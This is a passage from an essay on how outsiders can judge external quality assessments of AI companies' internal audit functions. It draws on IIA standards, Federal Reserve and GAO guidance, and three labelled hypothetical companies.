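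An outsider should first read the scores for Standards 6.2, 7.1 and 8.1, because a function can pass overall despite a low score on one of them. Seeing a good overall grade first may also make the reader too quick to explain away a low score.

Standard 6.2 covers the charter, 7.1 covers organizational independence, and 8.1 covers what the chief audit executive reports to the board, including disagreements with management. At Wells Fargo, the reports were misleading even though the reporting line was good.

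If only the charter scores low, the cause may be a drafting problem, but if 7.1 scores low, the reader should not rely on the pass until they know why. Full scores on all three are good evidence of a sound structure, but managers can still apply pressure informally.

Assessments from before 2025 use different numbers for the standards. The nearest equivalents are 1000 (purpose, authority and responsibility), 1110 (organizational independence) and 1111 (direct interaction with the board), each of which has a separate mark in the scorecard that UN Women (2023) published.

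### 4. Find out whether anyone looked at safety audits

The reader needs lists of the company's main risks, its recent audits and the files the assessor read. Comparing the first two lists shows whether internal audit examined AI safety. If the assessor read none of the AI safety audits, the rating is at best indirect evidence about their quality.

An outsider can use bank guidance to judge how often internal auditors should examine a serious risk. The Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement*, issued in 2013 for institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, calls for an audit of high-risk areas at least every 12 to 18 months. It also says that banks that choose their audits by ranking risks each year should get the audit committee's approval to leave out a significant risk. An AI company whose internal auditors last examined its tests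 for dangerous abilities three years ago would fall well short of this standard.

There may be a good reason for a gap. Schuett notes that the Standards require the chief audit executive to coordinate with others who provide assurance and to consider relying on their work. Internal audit may therefore have left model testing to an outside specialist. If so, the reader should ask whether anyone checked what the specialist covered. One likely omission is the risk from models that a company uses internally before release, which outside checks largely miss, according to Gomez and colleagues.

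### 5. Ask what has changed since

The IIA's reasons for considering an early reassessment, such as staff turnover and new audit methods, are also reasons to distrust an old rating.

Rapid growth can also make an assessment out of date. A company with 800 employees and six internal auditors has one auditor for every 133 people. If it grows to 4,000 employees and hires two more auditors, it has one for every 500, and an old favorable score on resources is then weak evidence that internal audit has enough staff.

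Federal Reserve examiners who want to rely on a bank's internal auditors should check at least once a year for significant changes in the audit committee, the auditors' independence and competence, and the quality of their methods and working papers. An outsider usually can't do that, but can ask for the results of the company's latest internal quality assessment. Since the company's own staff produce it, any problems they admit are more informative than their reassurances.

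The most worrying change since an assessment is that the chief executive has chosen a new chief audit executive without real involvement from the board. The old score on Standard 7.1 is then based on a relationship that no longer exists.

### 6. Look for evidence the assessor didn't have

A pass adds only a little to what the reader already believed, so evidence from outside the assessment can matter more than the rating. Four requests seem most useful:

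- The board's records on hiring, paying and removing the chief audit executive. If two have left in three years, the reader should ask why, and preferably ask the people who left.
- A list of records, systems and meetings that internal auditors asked to see and didn't, or saw only after a long delay.
- A list of audits that the company canceled, postponed or narrowed, with the name of the person who decided. The Federal Reserve expects audit committees to hear about high-risk audits that a bank cancels or defers.
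- A repeat of one safety audit by a specialist, with the reader choosing which audit.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, sets standards for government auditors and requires peer reviews of their work. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* allows reviewers to sample files from terminated audits, because the files may show that an audit ended under outside pressure. External quality assessors normally sample only completed audits.

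The specialist who repeats a safety audit should also look for findings that never reached the final report. The Federal Reserve wants banks' working papers to explain any issues that auditors waived, and an AI company's auditors could do the same. One clean result is only mildly reassuring, because if three in ten safety audits were unsound, an audit chosen at random would still be sound 70% of the time.

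If the company will agree to only one of the four requests, the reader should ask for the list of canceled and narrowed audits. The list is short, contains few technical secrets and can reveal a kind of pressure that assessors easily miss. A fast-changing company should have changed its audit plan at some point, so an empty list is less reassuring than one showing that an executive tried to cancel an audit, the chief audit executive objected, and the board reinstated it.

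### Three invented companies

Larkfield develops AI models and wants liability insurance. The only evidence it offers is a statement on its website that its internal audit function conforms with the Standards. From this, an insurer can conclude only that Larkfield has people it calls internal auditors and claims to follow the Standards.

The insurer should ask when Larkfield adopted the Standards and when it last had an external assessment. If Larkfield adopted them in 2025 and has until 2030 to get its first assessment, the statement may be legitimate, and the insurer shouldn't treat the missing assessment as a failure. But it should set the premium as if the statement weren't there, and ask for the charter and the latest self-assessment.

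An outsider validated Marlow's self-assessment in December 2022, with the top grade on the old scale. At the time, Marlow had five internal auditors and sold scheduling software to hospitals. It now trains large models and has 20 internal auditors, three of whom were there in 2022, under a new chief audit executive. The result is valid for another year, but most of the people and work it covers have little to do with the company today.

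A pension fund considering an investment in Marlow can conclude that the company's internal audit had orderly procedures in 2022 and that the validator found no serious fault with its reporting line. The fund should ask how the board chose the new chief audit executive and whether internal audit has ever examined a model. Marlow needs another assessment by December 2027 anyway, so the fund could reasonably refuse to invest unless Marlow brings it forward, pays for a full external assessment and has the assessor read some safety audits.

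Norden had a full assessment in September 2026 and passed with general achievement. It got a partial score on Standard 7.1 because the chief audit executive also runs the team that decides whether new models comply with the company's safety framework. Nobody else audits that team. The charter discloses the arrangement, and the chief audit executive regularly meets the audit committee without managers present. The assessor read one safety audit.

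A bank worried about fraud at Norden could give the report considerable weight, since the conflict has little to do with payments or purchasing. A regulator interested in model releases should not rely on internal audit in that area, because the chief audit executive would be judging their own decisions. It should ask whether the board has approved a plan to separate the two jobs, and who will audit release decisions in the meantime.

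| Claim | Larkfield | Marlow | Norden |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider has checked internal audit | No evidence | Yes, but only a validation, in 2022 | Yes, in 2026 |
| Internal audit can take bad news to the board | No evidence | Weak and out of date | Good evidence on structure |
| Internal audit can judge model releases independently | No evidence | No evidence | Evidence against |
| Its safety audits are technically sound | No evidence | No evidence | Little evidence, from one file |

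Norden is the only one of the three with a known fault, but that doesn't necessarily make it the worst, because it is also the only one where an outsider has recently had a proper chance to find faults.

### Ways around confidentiality

Companies have fair reasons to keep a report private. It may describe security weaknesses, and in a team of five, everyone will know whom a criticism is about.

Disclosure to a regulator deals with most of these concerns, since regulators are used to keeping information confidential. But other outsiders may never learn what the regulator concluded. Under the Federal Reserve's policy, examiners tell the chief audit executive whether they consider internal audit effective, but the policy does not provide for telling investors.

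Even within government, a right to share information can be narrow. In 2020 Lord Maude's review of how the British government runs its central functions recommended ending the custom of keeping internal audit reports confidential to the body concerned. The UK government's *Protocol for sharing internal audit reports*, written in response, covers only exceptional circumstances. The full version, *Internal Audit Sharing Protocol*, also has a section on a veto for the principal accounting officer, normally the department's most senior civil servant, who may be the person a bad report would embarrass most.

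An investor or insurer could instead read the report under a confidentiality agreement, perhaps in a room where they can't make copies. UNFPA, the UN's population agency, has a procedure for viewing internal audit reports that it doesn't publish, according to its *Disclosure of Internal Audit Reports*. Gomez and colleagues discuss time limits and clean rooms as ways to give internal auditors access to sensitive material, and both could also work for readers of an assessment.

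The drawback of reading an assessment in confidence is that the reader can't warn anyone else. That could defeat the purpose for a researcher, who should agree in advance on what they may publish, such as the assessment's date and the score on Standard 7.1. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's confidential risk reports, which suggests that an AI company might accept such terms.

A third possibility is a published summary. GAO expects government audit bodies that report to outsiders to publish their latest peer review report, but not any separate letter detailing the findings. Internal audit bodies need only give the report to those who oversee the organization. A summary may contain little. For example, GAO's *Peer Review Reports* records that another agency's inspector general gave GAO's own inspector general a "pass" in 2024, with a standard sentence about quality control.

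A more useful summary for an AI company could still fit on one page. It would give the date and form of the assessment, the assessor's other work for the company, the three scores with reasons, and the number of safety files the assessor read. However, assessors may hesitate to give a low score if the public will see it.

Another GAO rule largely avoids this problem by saying that auditors who use another audit organization's work should ask for its latest peer review report, and that the organization should provide it. GAO's *External Peer Review*, an earlier version of the standards, has the same rule. An AI company's insurer, or the outside auditor of its safety controls, could have a similar right to see the external quality assessment.

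### Changes that would help outsiders

Assessors would have less reason to be lenient if someone other than the client chose them. The Dutch list of approved assessors narrows the choice but leaves it with the client, and GAO also lets government auditors select their own peer reviewers. In bank supervision, the Federal Reserve's own examiners judge internal audit, so the bank doesn't choose them. This requires a regulator with enough skilled staff, and building one for AI would be expensive. Examiners also make mistakes, as the OCC's early defense of Wells Fargo's auditors suggests.

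A cheaper option is to check assessors' work afterwards. In the AICPA's peer review program for accounting firms, the bodies that administer reviews carried out 177 checks on reviews and reviewers in 2024. Such checks can catch careless reviewers, but firms can still shop around for a lenient reviewer.

An AI company's main insurer could choose the assessor from a few candidates whom the audit committee considers qualified. The insurer has to pay if things go wrong, so it has little reason to want a lenient assessment. But it might want a harsh one if that would justify a higher premium.

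Shorter intervals are easier to arrange because the Standards already allow a board to have assessments more often. GAO requires a peer review every three years, generally covering one year of work. Moving from five years to three would mean five assessments in 15 years instead of three, raising the cost by two-thirds if the price per assessment stayed the same. The Dutch experience with postponements suggests there might also be too few assessors.

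Even if full assessments were more frequent, about ten major models could appear between them, compared with 17 now. A short annual check of the reporting line, the audit plan and canceled audits would probably be better value than frequent full assessments.

The company could also have internal audit reassessed after a serious incident. Under a similar Federal Reserve policy, management should analyze what went wrong after a fraud or a large loss, and internal audit should evaluate that analysis. Sometimes internal audit should also do its own analysis, including how to improve its own processes. But internal auditors may then be judging their own failure. UNOPS avoided that problem by bringing in KPMG after its losses, but KPMG's review could be criticized for relying on hindsight.

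A reassessment would also cost money and take up attention during a crisis, and managers might avoid calling something an incident if doing so triggered a reassessment. The company should therefore define the trigger in advance, for example as any safety incident it must report by law. To limit hindsight bias, the assessor could record what internal audit had planned and found before the incident, and only then read the incident investigation.

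The most valuable change for judging safety audits would be to put a technical expert on the assessment team. AI developers already hire outside specialists to test their models. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, explains that outside assessors can offer specialized expertise and independent methods but can't replace a company's own safety processes. The expert on an assessment team would have the smaller job of judging whether the internal auditors' safety files make technical sense, which might take only a few days for three or four files.

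Finding someone qualified is difficult. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists finding enough qualified auditors among the challenges for independent AI audits, and Gomez and colleagues describe the specialists needed for model-level audits as scarce.

They see advantages in having an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. But any specialist who helps internal audit would have a conflict of interest in assessing it. A company that wants a credible assessment in 2028 may need to keep one or two good specialists away from its internal audit work until then.
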